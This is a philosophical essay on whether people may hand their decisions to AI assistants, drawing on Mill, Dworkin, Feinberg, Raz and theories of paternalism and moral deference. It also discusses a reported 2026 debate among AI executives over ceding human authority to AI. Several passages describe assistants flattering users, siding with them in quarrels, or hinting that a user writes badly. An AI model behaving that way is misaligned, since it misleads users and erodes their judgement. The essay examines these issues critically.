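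On most theories of autonomy, Ana's wish is her own, because she endorses it, nobody manipulated her into it, and she still trusts her own judgement. So other people have a reason not to stand in her way, but they don't have to help her. A friend or a developer could refuse to run Ana's love life without claiming to know what is good for her. It is harder to say whether there is any kind of surrender that others should refuse to recognise even when the person fully means it.

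### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that society should not interfere with a person's voluntary acts except to protect others. In *On Liberty* (1859) he made an exception for people who agree to become slaves. Most countries he considered civilised would treat such an agreement as void, and he thought they were right.

Mill argued for respecting people's choices because choosing a way of life is evidence that they find it desirable or at least endurable, and because people usually do best when they pursue their own good in their own way. But a person who sells themselves into slavery gives up all later choices. Because they can't leave, their staying is no longer evidence that they find that life desirable or endurable. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that someone be "free not to be free".

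Critics object that this contradicts Mill's own principle. The would-be slave harms nobody else, and voiding the agreement for their sake looks like the paternalism that Mill otherwise rejects. Stephen Kershnar's *A liberal argument for slavery* (2003) argues that people can waive the right not to be enslaved, so a general presumption in favour of free contract means that the law should permit such agreements, even if the consequences are not desirable.

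Gerald Dworkin drew the opposite lesson from Mill's exception, that paternalism is justified when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person concerned. Sneddon (2001) points out in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?* that Dworkin thought this also justified compulsory seat belts, motorcycle helmets and fluoride in the water supply. A principle that broad could easily apply to Ana. An overseer could take away the scripts if they believed that writing her own messages would keep more options open for her.

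Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus paternalism*, rejects this argument by separating freedom from autonomy. He defines freedom as the opportunity to act on one's desires, and autonomy as the right to make voluntary choices about one's own life and take responsibility for what follows. Stopping someone from selling themselves into slavery may leave them with more freedom later, but it takes this decision away from them. Sneddon replies that "autonomy" can mean making an autonomous choice, which he calls shallow autonomy, or being an autonomous person, which he calls deep autonomy. He thinks society may sometimes limit shallow autonomy to protect deep autonomy. The two hardly conflict if Ana lets the assistant decide about one apology, but they conflict more as she hands over more of her life.

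Joel Feinberg, whose work on the limits of the criminal law is a standard defence of personal sovereignty, could not simply adopt Mill's argument. According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg's position gives people authority over their own futures, including authority to waive almost all their later freedom. Arneson gives the example of young people who take up smoking because it suits their self-image. The choice is still theirs, even though they know that older smokers tend to regret it.

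Feinberg asks whether a choice is voluntary enough, and he sets a higher standard when the possible harm is larger or harder to reverse. In "Legal Paternalism" (1971), he suggested that a state might presume that no slavery contract meets the standard, because any test of voluntariness can fail and a mistake would be terrible. This rule is sensible for a court, but it rests on doubt about the evidence, so it gives no reason to refuse a person whose choice really was voluntary.

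In *Freedom Not to be Free* (1990), David Archard defends Mill's exception as consistent with Mill's principle. On this kind of reading, the reason for respecting choices does not apply to a choice that would end all further choosing, so refusing to recognise a slavery contract overrides nothing the principle protects. C. L. Ten reached a similar result by asking how slavery differs from other contracts that limit freedom, such as a job. His answer, as Pérez Salazar explains in *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism* (2021), is that the slavery contract is irrevocable and removes the slave's power to choose a different status later. Ten would let someone live as another person's slave for life, as long as they kept choosing it, but would not let the law hold them to it. In Pérez Salazar's words, people have a right to make mistakes but "cannot relinquish the possibility of correcting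 them".

Ten's answer is the most useful for an overseer because it explains why slavery is a special case without requiring any view about what Ana ought to value. Its drawback is that an exit could ruin the arrangement for some people. Frederick (2014), in *Voluntary Slavery*, imagines one such person, who would be most fulfilled in complete service to someone else but knows that he would quit whenever it got hard. Frederick thinks the law should enforce such contracts for a fixed term but not for life, since anyone can be wrong about what will fulfil them.

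Mill would probably have rejected even a surrender for a fixed term. Pérez Salazar quotes an 1871 letter in which Mill called for strict laws against contracts that bound Chinese labourers to particular employers in the United States. The workers could go home or settle when the contracts ended, but Mill still called the arrangement slavery. A surrender with an end date can still give one side too much power while it lasts.

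### Serving others without servility

Some people may object to Ana's wish because they think she shows too little respect for herself, not because they think she is giving up her freedom. Thomas Hill's "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973) describes a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves whenever his job requires it. She forms few interests of her own and treats those she has as less important than his. She is happy with this because she believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family.

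Hill's complaint is that the wife either fails to understand that she has the same moral standing as her husband or places too little value on it. He doesn't object to every concession she makes. A woman who knows and values her rights, but lets her husband choose the dinner guests because she doesn't care who comes, isn't servile in this sense.

So the same words to an assistant can mean different things. "You know better than me" may be an accurate remark about tax law, but it is servile if the user means that their own wishes don't count. An overseer could ask Ana whether she would feel entitled to complain if the assistant invited her partner's parents to stay without asking her. Hill's worry applies to her if she says that the assistant must have had its reasons and she has no business objecting, but not if she says she would be furious.

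Mill disapproved of servile lives but also thought the state should be neutral between ways of living, which critics see as another inconsistency. Fuchs (2001), in *Autonomy, slavery, and Mill's critique of paternalism*, defends him as a consistent utilitarian who saw a close connection between autonomy and happiness. A simpler defence is that thinking a life is bad for someone doesn't commit you to preventing it. A friend can tell Ana that she is wasting a talent for blunt, funny letters and still leave the decision to her.

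Some people do seem to serve others with their self-respect intact. Frederick describes people whose self-respect depends on serving well, and gives the example of Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who manages a staff of seventeen and strives for a dignity worthy of his position. The example is less reassuring than Frederick suggests, because Stevens also trusted his employer's judgement on politics, and the employer turned out to have been helping the Nazis. Stevens was right to take pride in running the house well, but he had stopped asking what purpose his work served. Near the end of the novel, he reflects that he can't even claim to have made his own mistakes.

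The philosopher Andrea Westlund suggests a test that separates these two kinds of service. She argues that a deferential person can still be autonomous if they are ready to answer for their deference when someone questions it. Ana can answer for hers by saying that she finds these decisions exhausting, that quarrels have become shorter and that she would stop if her partner minded. If her only answer were that the assistant had told her it was fine, she would be relying on its judgement even about whether to defer to it.

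### Vows of obedience

Monks and nuns who promise lifelong obedience are a hard case for anyone who thinks that a broad surrender of judgement can never be autonomous. Mill called the individual Jesuit "the slave of his order", but many people enter religious life after years of thought, can explain why they did so and remain glad of it. It would be strange to say that they have never governed their own lives.

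The way religious orders accept these vows matters as much as the vows themselves. The Catholic Church requires at least a year as a novice and three years under temporary vows before anyone takes permanent ones, and members can later ask for release. Ignatius of Loyola, who founded the Jesuits, demanded strict obedience but excepted commands that would involve sin, so members still had to judge whether a command was sinful. No modern state forces a monk who leaves to return.

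Ana's arrangement is easier to leave, but she entered it with much less preparation. A novice gets to know the community and its rule before promising to obey. The rule also changes slowly, whereas a developer can change Ana's assistant overnight.

### One decision, a whole domain, or the way back

Frederick's comparison of slavery with employment helps to show that surrenders of autonomy can differ in scope, or how much of a life they cover, and in reversibility. An employee agrees to follow another person's instructions only about the job and during working hours, and can leave. A slave must obey in every part of life and cannot leave.

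| What Ana gives up | Example | What she keeps |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | The assistant decides whether she apologises tonight | She can decide for herself tomorrow |
| A domain | It decides everything she says to her partner | She can overrule it or end the arrangement, and she runs the rest of her life |
| The capacity to take decisions back | She can no longer tell whether its decisions are good, or can't bear to act without it | She may have a right to stop that she is unable to use |

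An overseer has almost no reason to object to the first. The second also deserves respect if Ana understands it, though someone should occasionally check that she still wants it. The third comes closest to Mill's slavery contract, though it can happen without a contract. A chatbot can't own Ana or force her to come back, but after five years of following its decisions, she might have no idea what to say to her partner without it. She could still end the arrangement, but she would have little basis for deciding whether to do so.

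Most people think a person may give a kidney to a twin even though the donor can't get it back, so irreversibility alone isn't enough reason to object to a choice. The donor can still make decisions about everything else, including whether the gift was a mistake. Ana risks losing the ability to make that kind of assessment. This is also why it matters how much she hands over. If she hands over only her messages, she still exercises her judgement at work and with friends, and can notice if the relationship is going badly. She would lose that remaining practice if she handed over those parts of her life too.

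Writing about government, Mill thought that people should often do things for themselves even when officials would do them better, because doing so exercises their judgement and strengthens their active faculties. He called this a question of development, separate from questions of liberty. The benefit of practice is a reason for the assistant to suggest that Ana handle an easy message herself now and then, but not a reason for anyone to make her do so.

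Other people's expectations can also make an arrangement harder to leave. Mill cites Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that agreements for personal service should bind people only for a limited time, and that either spouse should be free to end a marriage. Mill adds that someone who has encouraged another person to rely on them takes on moral obligations, even if the law lets them leave. Ana has no such obligation to the assistant, because it has not built its life around her. But she may owe something to her partner, who perhaps agreed to move in with her because she seemed patient in her messages.

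### When deferring serves a person's own reasons

An overseer can use reversibility and scope to assess how dangerous it is for someone to hand over judgement, but not whether doing so makes sense. Joseph Raz gave the best-known answer to the second question in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). According to his normal justification thesis, an authority is legitimate for a person if that person would probably do better at acting on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by weighing those reasons themselves.

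Raz uses an arbitrator as his model of authority. Two people in a dispute agree to accept the arbitrator's decision, which should rest on the same considerations they would have argued about. Once the arbitrator has decided, they act on the decision and stop weighing those considerations. If they treated the decision as one more argument to weigh, they would lose the benefit of having asked for it.

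Raz wrote mainly about governments, which claim a right to be obeyed. An assistant claims no such right, but his thesis can still help a user decide when to treat the assistant's answer as final. The thesis also implies that a person can have good reason to defer to an authority on one subject but not on another. For example, an expert on medicines may have no reason to defer to the government about drug safety, though the rest of us do.

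Raz added a second condition, that deference is warranted only where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. A parent may know better than their adult daughter which career would suit her, but she may still have good reason to choose for herself.

Technical advice usually meets both conditions. If Ana wants to recover photographs from a failing disk, all that matters is getting them back, and she loses nothing of value by following steps she doesn't understand. She can also see whether the steps worked. She should still refuse advice that is clearly mistaken. Raz pointed out that someone can tell a long sum is wrong without redoing it, for instance if the total is a whole number but exactly one of the figures has a fraction. Similarly, Ana needs no expertise to refuse an instruction to wipe the disk first.

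Medical advice is more mixed. An assistant may be much better than a patient at estimating how likely a drug is to relieve pain and how likely it is to cloud the mind, but how much a clear mind is worth depends on the patient. The dying Freud refused strong painkillers so that he could think, and another patient with the same prognosis could reasonably take them. A patient can defer to the assistant about the odds and keep the final choice. Some very ill people want to hand over that choice too, because they can't face the burden of choosing. Raz's second condition doesn't rule this out, because it depends on how important it is for that person to decide.

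Romantic advice is the least suitable kind for deference, because part of what Ana's partner wants from an apology is to learn what she thinks. If the assistant decides that she is sorry and finds the words, the apology may end the quarrel, but he will learn nothing about her from it. However good the assistant is, it can't solve this by deciding for her. Other romantic decisions don't have this problem. If the assistant tells her that midnight is a bad time to discuss money, she can take the advice. People in happy arranged marriages have deferred to their parents on the much larger question of whom to marry, usually while keeping a veto.

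The first condition can fail as well. An arbitrator who wanted to be popular with one side would not be deciding on the right reasons, however experienced they were. Cheng and colleagues found that assistants often take the user's side in a quarrel even when the user is in the wrong. Newer assistants may do better, but Ana would need evidence of this, beyond the assistant's confidence and her liking for its answers, before letting one judge her quarrels.

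### Deferring about right and wrong

Suppose Ana kissed a colleague at a party and asks the assistant whether she has to tell her partner. She knows all the facts and wants only the moral verdict. Many people who would happily defer to the assistant about a disk find her request disturbing, and philosophers disagree about why.

Alison Hills, in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why something is wrong and to work out what follows in similar cases. Without it, Hills argues, Eleanor can do the right thing but can't do it for the reasons that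 make it right.

Sarah McGrath thinks our discomfort with moral deference is a puzzle for anyone who believes in moral facts. If there are facts about right and wrong, some people should know more of them than others, and deferring to them should be as sensible as deferring to a good doctor. Part of her explanation is that moral experts are hard to identify. We can check a weather forecaster by waiting for the weather, but we have no independent way to check someone's moral verdicts. We can only compare them with our own judgement, which is what we were hoping to replace.

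In "A Defense of Moral Deference" (2014), David Enoch discusses someone who must decide whether to support a war and knows that a friend judges such questions more reliably. Enoch argues that if they follow their own judgement anyway, they knowingly accept a higher risk of wronging the people who would suffer from the war. He agrees that something valuable is missing when people defer, but thinks it would be self-indulgent to put one's own moral achievement ahead of the possible victims.

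Enoch's argument is strong where he can assume that the friend is more reliable, but McGrath's problem is that Ana can't easily establish this about an assistant. If she must act tonight, it is reasonable to give more weight to a warning than to a permission. Suppose she is hoping not to tell her partner. If the assistant says she should, its answer is less likely to be flattery. If it says she can keep quiet, it is telling her what she wants to hear, which assistants have a known tendency to do.

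Hills's point suggests a better request. Ana could ask for the strongest reasons on each side, such as what her partner would want to know and what telling him would achieve, and then decide for herself. She would still be relying on the assistant, but she could explain her decision to him afterwards. Being able to explain it matters more here than in Enoch's example, because the person she may have wronged is likely to ask for her reasons.

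### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI executives argued in public about whether societies should hand decisions to AI. Madison Mills (2026) of Axios reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees agreed that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. Anthropic replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often advocated human control and that it trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

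Mills also cited Amodei, who had said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. Raz's second condition allows for such cases.

Other executives rejected a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* also quotes him as saying that a cure for cancer in return for losing "all agency and control and voice" would be "a terrible sales pitch". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the expectation of a handover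 was extremely common among people working on AI safety, though not all of them welcomed it.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces much of his post. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for such decisions. He thought this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He also said the article had confused governing the world with completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

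*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), published in Newsweek, reported that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they spoke of human control while building much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

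Those remarks are compatible with his reply if the life-critical cases are like driving, where nearly everyone wants the same result and a safer driver is better. But some life-critical decisions are also political. Software could choose which patient gets a kidney, but that choice is also a judgement about whose claim comes first. A hospital that handed the choice to AI would be doing both of the things Amodei wants to keep apart. Wang and Altman leave a similar gap, since opposing a handover of society doesn't settle which tasks would amount to one.

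Ana's consent can't serve as a model for a majority that wants to hand over government. She can hand over her own decisions, but the majority would also be deciding for people who voted against the handover and for children who had no vote. Mill insisted that a person's freedom in his own affairs does not extend to acting for others as if their affairs were his.

People's ability to take judgement back is also harder to protect. Mill warned that if a bureaucracy recruited all the ablest people and ran everything, the public would lack the practical experience to criticise or check it. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's similar fear that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. This could happen gradually, through delegations that are each sensible, without anyone voting for a handover. People might keep the legal right to overrule the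 systems but be unable to tell when they should use it.

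## Deciding whether interference for the user's own good is justified

Suppose the developer looks into the cases of Ben, Carla and Ana, and changes the assistant so that it comments on a draft to a partner but no longer writes one. All three complain, and the developer replies that they will be better off writing for themselves. Many people would criticize this as paternalistic, although some paternalism is easy to defend.

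### What makes an act paternalistic

Gerald Dworkin, whose theory of autonomy excludes desires that come from manipulation, also gave the standard definition of paternalism. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, someone acts paternalistically towards another person if three things are true:

- what they do, or fail to do, interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy;
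- the person has not consented to it;
- they do it only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

If Carla tells the assistant on Sunday to refuse her on Monday, the refusal isn't paternalistic, because she asked for it. Removing the scripts because they mislead the partners who receive them wouldn't be paternalistic either, since the aim would be to protect the partners. Decisions often have several motives, and Dworkin wonders whether "only" is too strict for a law that legislators passed for paternalistic reasons when other reasons would have been enough.

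Interference is the hardest part of the definition to apply. Dworkin imagines a father who thinks one of his children is bad with money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend for the child's benefit. His motive looks paternalistic, but the child had no legal claim to the money, so the father doesn't seem to have interfered with anyone's liberty. Ana has no claim to the scripts either, so by this definition the developer may not have treated her paternalistically.

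A rule can also look paternalistic when it helps people get what they already want. Dworkin's essay *Paternalism*, from the early 1970s, discusses a law against working more than forty hours a week. Each employee may want shorter hours for everyone, yet gain by working longer if the others keep to the limit. The law then carries out the employees' own judgement. A campus-wide ban on TikTok would do the same for students who would pay to be rid of it but won't quit unless others do. It would also restrict students who like TikTok, and the ban's supporters would need a separate justification for that.

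### The unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty*, Mill describes someone about to cross a bridge that other people know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn the person, anyone may seize them and turn them back. Mill argues that this does not really infringe the person's liberty, because liberty is doing what one desires and the person "does not desire to fall into the river". When harm is possible but not certain, others should only warn the person and let them decide, unless they are a child, delirious or too agitated to think clearly.

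Soft paternalists would stop the walker only to find out whether they know about the bridge and are acting voluntarily. If the walker knows and still wants to cross, even in order to die, soft paternalists would let them go. Hard paternalists think it is sometimes right to stop the walker anyway.

The difference depends on what makes a choice voluntary. Arneson sets out Feinberg's account, on which a choice is less than fully voluntary if the person makes it under coercion, because of a factual mistake or bad reasoning, while too emotional to think clearly, or without enough care. Few choices are free of all these faults, so Feinberg asks only that a choice be voluntary enough.

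The earlier checks on manipulation, information and consent therefore tell an overseer which kind of paternalism they would need.

| User | What the checks found | What a soft paternalist may do |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | He thinks he writes badly because the assistant kept hinting at it | Stop the hints, show them to him and let him choose again |
| Carla | She knows the facts but keeps breaking her own resolution | Help her keep it, if she wants the help |
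| Derek | He knows he may regret becoming a poet | Make sure he understands the risk, then accept his answer |
| Ana | She knows the facts, can stop and still wants to hand over decisions | Offer advice |

Carla's case resembles one of Dworkin's examples, a smoker who knows the dangers and wants to stop but lacks the willpower. Dworkin has no objection in principle to forcing such people to carry out their own goals. In practice, though, a ban on cigarettes also affects smokers who don't want to stop. Scripts are easier to deal with because the developer can give Carla a setting that doesn't change anyone else's assistant.

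An overseer might want to stop Derek because Derek would be grateful later. On Feinberg's view, that would still be hard paternalism, because Derek, like Arneson's young smokers, has authority over his own future.

Soft paternalism can permit more interference than its name suggests. In *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, a survey of the debate, Begon points out that people can use it to justify banning an activity for everyone because many do it without thinking. Officials may also set the standard of competence so high that it excludes groups they already distrust. A developer could decide, for instance, that lonely users can't mean what they say about their companions. Arneson adds that some people dislike careful deliberation and would rather act on impulse. If Carla were one of them, her hasty choices on Mondays might express her values better than her Sunday resolutions. When someone's choice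 is faulty, an overseer has a reason to correct the fault but isn't entitled to take over the decision.

### Why Ana might be right to object

Mill gave practical reasons for leaving competent adults alone. They know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else, and they care more about how their lives go. Society has to rely on general assumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit the case. If the developer removed scripts for everyone, it would apply to Ana a rule it made for users like Ben.

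An assistant with five years of Ana's messages may have a record of things she has forgotten, but it has no record of what her partner says over breakfast. The people who write its rules know about her only through statistics on users as a group.

These reasons support a presumption against paternalism but not the absolute ban that Mill wanted. Dworkin notes that Mill admitted large exceptions to the claim that people are the best judges of their own interests. Dworkin finds a second argument in Mill, that being able to choose is good even when the choice is unwise. If that is right, a happier relationship might not make up for taking the decision away from Ana. The presumption applies only to adults. With children, Mill thought that the people who oppose interference have to make the case against it.

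The philosopher Seana Shiffrin focuses on the motive for interfering. As Begon presents her account, people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement for someone else's, on a matter properly under that person's control, because they think their own is better. This can happen even when both people agree on the goal. Hiding the cigarettes of a friend who has said she wants to quit is paternalistic because it shows distrust of her will.

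Jonathan Quong defines paternalism as an attempt to benefit someone, motivated by a negative judgement about their ability to manage the situation well even with the relevant information. He argues that this treats an adult as if they couldn't pursue their own good, and so gives them an inferior status.

Ben's case differs from Ana's under Quong's assumption about information. The developer can tell Ben about the hints without insulting him, because nobody could expect him to have noticed them. It has no similar information to give Ana, so if it withholds the scripts for her own good, it must think that she reasons badly, lacks willpower or can't manage her emotions.

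But a low opinion of someone's judgement needn't be an insult. Everyone reasons badly at times, and Carla trusts her own judgement on Mondays no more than the overseer does. Begon considers another explanation of what is wrong with paternalism, that respect for people's autonomy should keep others from acting on such doubts, even justified ones. This fits Ana's complaint better. She may not care what the developer thinks of her, as long as it leaves the decision to her.

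### Predictable mistakes

In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) argues that autonomy is not valuable enough to justify what people lose through their own mistakes. If a man were about to drink antifreeze, thinking it was a sports drink, and didn't believe a warning, Conly would grab his arm. She thinks many everyday choices are similar, because people predictably fail to reach their own goals. She would ban cigarettes, because smokers typically wish they had never started, and about 20% of American adults were still smoking when she wrote, despite public education and high prices.

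Conly also doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between informed and uninformed choices. Motorcyclists who ride without helmets often know that it is dangerous but may not vividly imagine life after a serious injury, so they only "sort of know". Such partial knowledge may also explain why the sycophancy warnings that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had so little effect. It is a serious problem for soft paternalists, who rely on information to fix uninformed choices. Conly proposes instead that interference is permissible if it benefits people more than it harms them, counting psychological and social harms.

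One can accept part of this and still believe that people have a right to decide for themselves. Arneson calls absolute opposition to paternalism "fanaticism" because interference varies so much in degree. A seat belt law and a theocracy that dictates almost every important choice are both paternalistic, but wearing a seat belt takes very little freedom from a driver and may save the driver's life.

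Conly's argument works best where people share a goal and keep acting against it. Almost nobody wants lung cancer, for example, yet many people smoke. Ana's goal is to have shorter and less exhausting quarrels, and the scripts seem to help. To call her choice a mistake, the overseer would have to add that she ought to care more about speaking for herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between mistaken beliefs and mistaken values with two men who jump out of a window, one because he believes he will float to the ground and the other because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous. Psychologists can show that people often make mistakes like the first man's, but this doesn't show that Ana has the wrong values.

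There is also little evidence of harm, and nobody has measured the effects of using scripts for years. Dworkin would require authorities to prove both the nature of a harm and its probability to a high standard, and wrote that it is "better ten men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty". Even Conly's more permissive test doesn't yet support taking the scripts from everyone, because nobody knows how much harm that would prevent. It might support a minor inconvenience, such as a short wait.

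### Protecting autonomy instead of welfare

The overseer could say they have no opinion about what would make Ana happy and only want to keep her able to run her own life, which opponents of paternalism also care about.

Dworkin is sympathetic to this argument, as his reading of Mill on slavery suggests. He thinks rational people would accept some restrictions, such as those on drugs that destroy mental capacities, as a kind of insurance against their own worst decisions.

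An overseer who interferes to protect Ana's autonomy rather than her welfare is still open to the charge of paternalism. Dworkin's definition covers a person's interests and values as well as their welfare, and Ana's future independence is one of her interests. Shiffrin's account applies too, because the overseer has substituted their own judgement for Ana's about how much independence she needs.

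The argument can still make interference easier to justify. An overseer who stops Ana for the sake of her comfort makes her trade autonomy for it, but one who protects her future autonomy can say she will have more autonomy in the end, if they have evidence for this. A drug that destroys the mind causes a severe and lasting loss, but Ana can still write and could stop using the scripts tomorrow. The overseer would be taking away a choice she has now to prevent a loss that may never come. The argument gets stronger as she approaches the point where she can't tell whether the assistant's decisions are good.

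A general policy of protecting autonomy could also justify constant meddling. Begon reports Steven Wall's point that if only autonomy matters, others may interfere with any choice that isn't autonomous, even a harmless one. An assistant that followed such a policy might ask users to examine their reasons for wanting a pizza before ordering it.

Some ways of protecting people's judgement aren't paternalistic. When the developer removes the hints about Ben's writing, it stops its own product from misleading him and doesn't override any of his decisions. A government might also require its officials to keep making some decisions that software could make for them. This would restrict the officials in order to protect the public from software errors that officials might otherwise lose the ability to recognise.

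### Better off as judged by whom?

The economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein hoped to help people without taking any options away, an approach they call libertarian paternalism. Its aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". It uses nudges, which are features of how a choice is presented that predictably change people's behaviour without forbidding anything or significantly changing economic incentives. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but no longer selling cake is not. Dworkin doubts that "paternalism" is the right word. Many nudges don't interfere with anyone's liberty or autonomy, so he thinks "benevolence" would do just as well.

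An assistant could nudge Carla by first asking what she wants her partner to understand, while offering a button that skips to a finished message. This seems to satisfy their standard, because on Sundays she says she wants to write for herself.

The economist Robert Sugden objects that people often have no settled judgement to consult. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he criticises the idea that each person has an inner rational self with consistent preferences, and that psychological errors stop them from acting on those preferences. Someone may take cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is. Neither choice need be a mistake, since they may want whatever catches their eye. Correcting their reasoning would then not reveal which they "really" prefer. A planner who puts the fruit first is relying on their own view of what people should eat.

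Sunstein replied in 2018 that the standard works for people who have a clear preference before the nudge and for people who recognise that they have a problem with self-control. But he conceded that it gives no unique answer when people would be content with either outcome, or when the nudge itself produces the preference by which they later judge it.

New users may well be in that position, since they may come to prefer whichever approach their assistant starts with, whether asking questions or writing finished messages. Carroll and colleagues found the same problem with judging a system by the standard its users end up with.

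Sugden's own approach is to give people more opportunities instead of steering them towards particular choices. The developer could offer both versions and make switching easy, but the assistant still has to open in one of them. Even without knowing what users really want, the developer has a reason to open with questions. Someone who finds them tedious can switch to scripts with one click, but after years of using scripts, a user may lack the confidence to go back.

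Nudges can also be objectionable because people don't notice them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a nudge limits someone's autonomy if they would reject its influence once they knew about it and it would then stop working. Secrecy may be unnecessary. In a study of end-of-life care, a default worked just as well after researchers disclosed that they had chosen it because defaults are usually effective. A developer that hides the reason for a default because it expects users to object has good grounds for thinking that they don't judge themselves better off.

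### Declining to supply a flattering assistant

Suppose Ana would also like an assistant that always takes her side, and a company refuses to make one. The company hasn't taken anything from her or stopped anyone else from selling her one, but Shiffrin thinks a refusal can still be paternalistic. If you won't help a friend put up shelves because you think they should learn carpentry and wouldn't without the push, you are treating them paternalistically, even though you haven't forced them to do anything. Quong's example is refusing to lend someone £50 for fear that they will spend it on heroin.

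On these accounts, whether the refusal is paternalistic depends on the company's reasons. The company might think that flattery is dishonest or unfair to absent partners, or that the product would hurt its reputation. None of these reasons is paternalistic. The refusal is paternalistic if the company thinks Ana would enjoy the flattery too much to notice what it was doing to her. The company may well have several of these reasons at once.

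Even a paternalistic refusal can be permissible. People may decline to lend their own money, and a company may decline to build a product it thinks is bad for its customers. But it should refuse openly. If it secretly gave Ana clumsy scripts so that she would lose interest in them, it would be deceiving her for her own good. Dworkin points out that such a lie can make an option harder to take while hiding the difficulty from the person. Ana might blame herself for asking badly, or conclude that no assistant could do better.

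A refusal also matters more when people have no alternative. If one of ten companies won't write scripts, Ana can use another. If all ten refuse, the effect on her is close to that of a ban. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, no other company could supply it to the users who depended on it. A company that has encouraged people to rely on a product has more reason to give them notice and time than one that never offered it.

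### From a refusal to a ban

| Measure | Example | What Ana can still do | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by one seller | One company's assistant won't write whole messages | Use another assistant | Honesty about the refusal, and more if she has no real alternative |
| Default | The assistant asks questions first unless she changes a setting | Change the setting | A reason the developer would be willing to tell her |
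| Design she can't avoid | Every script arrives after a ten-minute wait | Wait or leave | Benefits to other users that outweigh the cost to her |
| Legal ban | No company may offer scripts | Write the message herself or ask a friend | Strong evidence of serious harm that milder measures can't prevent |

Thaler and Sunstein argue that some choice architecture is inevitable, because any way of presenting options makes people more likely to choose some of them. This is a good reply to people who object to all defaults, since an assistant has to have some initial settings. But it doesn't justify a compulsory ten-minute wait, because the developer could leave it out or let Ana turn it off.

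A compulsory wait is more like a tax, except that it takes Ana's time instead of her money. Mill thought that taxing alcohol purely to make it harder to get differed from prohibiting it only in degree. Feinberg was more accepting of such taxes. According to Arneson, he opposed criminal bans on voluntary self-harm but accepted that a government might tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. Their disagreement matters more for a ten-hour wait than for a ten-second one, because ten hours would be too long for someone whose partner wants an answer tonight.

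A legal ban would restrict developers in order to protect users, which Dworkin calls impure paternalism. Dworkin rejects comparisons between such bans and pollution laws because people can't avoid polluted air, but can avoid the harm from cigarettes by not smoking. Ana could likewise avoid the harm from scripts by not asking for them. Dworkin suggests that impure paternalism may need stronger reasons than pure paternalism, because the people it restricts don't benefit. Mill objected to sales bans because he thought they infringed buyers' liberty.

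Mill had no such objection to labels. The state may require a seller to mark a bottle as poison, because "the buyer cannot wish not to know" what is in it. The sycophancy warnings show that such labels may not protect people very well, but a weak label doesn't prove that a ban is necessary. Dworkin thinks society should use the least restrictive measure that achieves its aim, even if that is expensive or inconvenient, and many measures fall between a label and a ban.

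### Who may decide

The developer can act fastest, but it has a conflict of interest. If it earns more when people use the assistant more, it has a financial reason to defend whatever they ask for as their free choice. It may also have a financial reason to remove a feature because it is expensive to run and say that it did so for users' sake. Someone who doesn't profit from the answer should therefore be able to check the developer's claims about what users want or need.

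Mill considered a similar problem with people who make a living by encouraging others in a vice. He thought that if people are allowed to do something, others should be allowed to advise them to do it, but he was less sure about advisers who profit from the advice. He set out the arguments for and against allowing public gambling houses without choosing between them. He was more definite about alcohol. He argued that the state may not ban the trade, because many people drink without harm, but that the sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness is "a real evil" and justifies restrictions on them that would otherwise violate liberty. This suggests that a state can regulate how companies encourage dependence while leaving Ana free to depend on an assistant.

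States have a different weakness, because a majority may use the law to impose its own idea of a good life on everyone. Conly replies that poor reasoning is a general human failing, so no group is entitled to rule over the rest, and only an elected government should make paternalistic laws. Requiring an elected government guards against rule by experts but not against an intolerant majority. People's objections to nudging also depend partly on their politics. In experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, people on the left mostly supported nudges when the examples served liberal aims and opposed them when the examples served conservative ones, and people on the right did the reverse.

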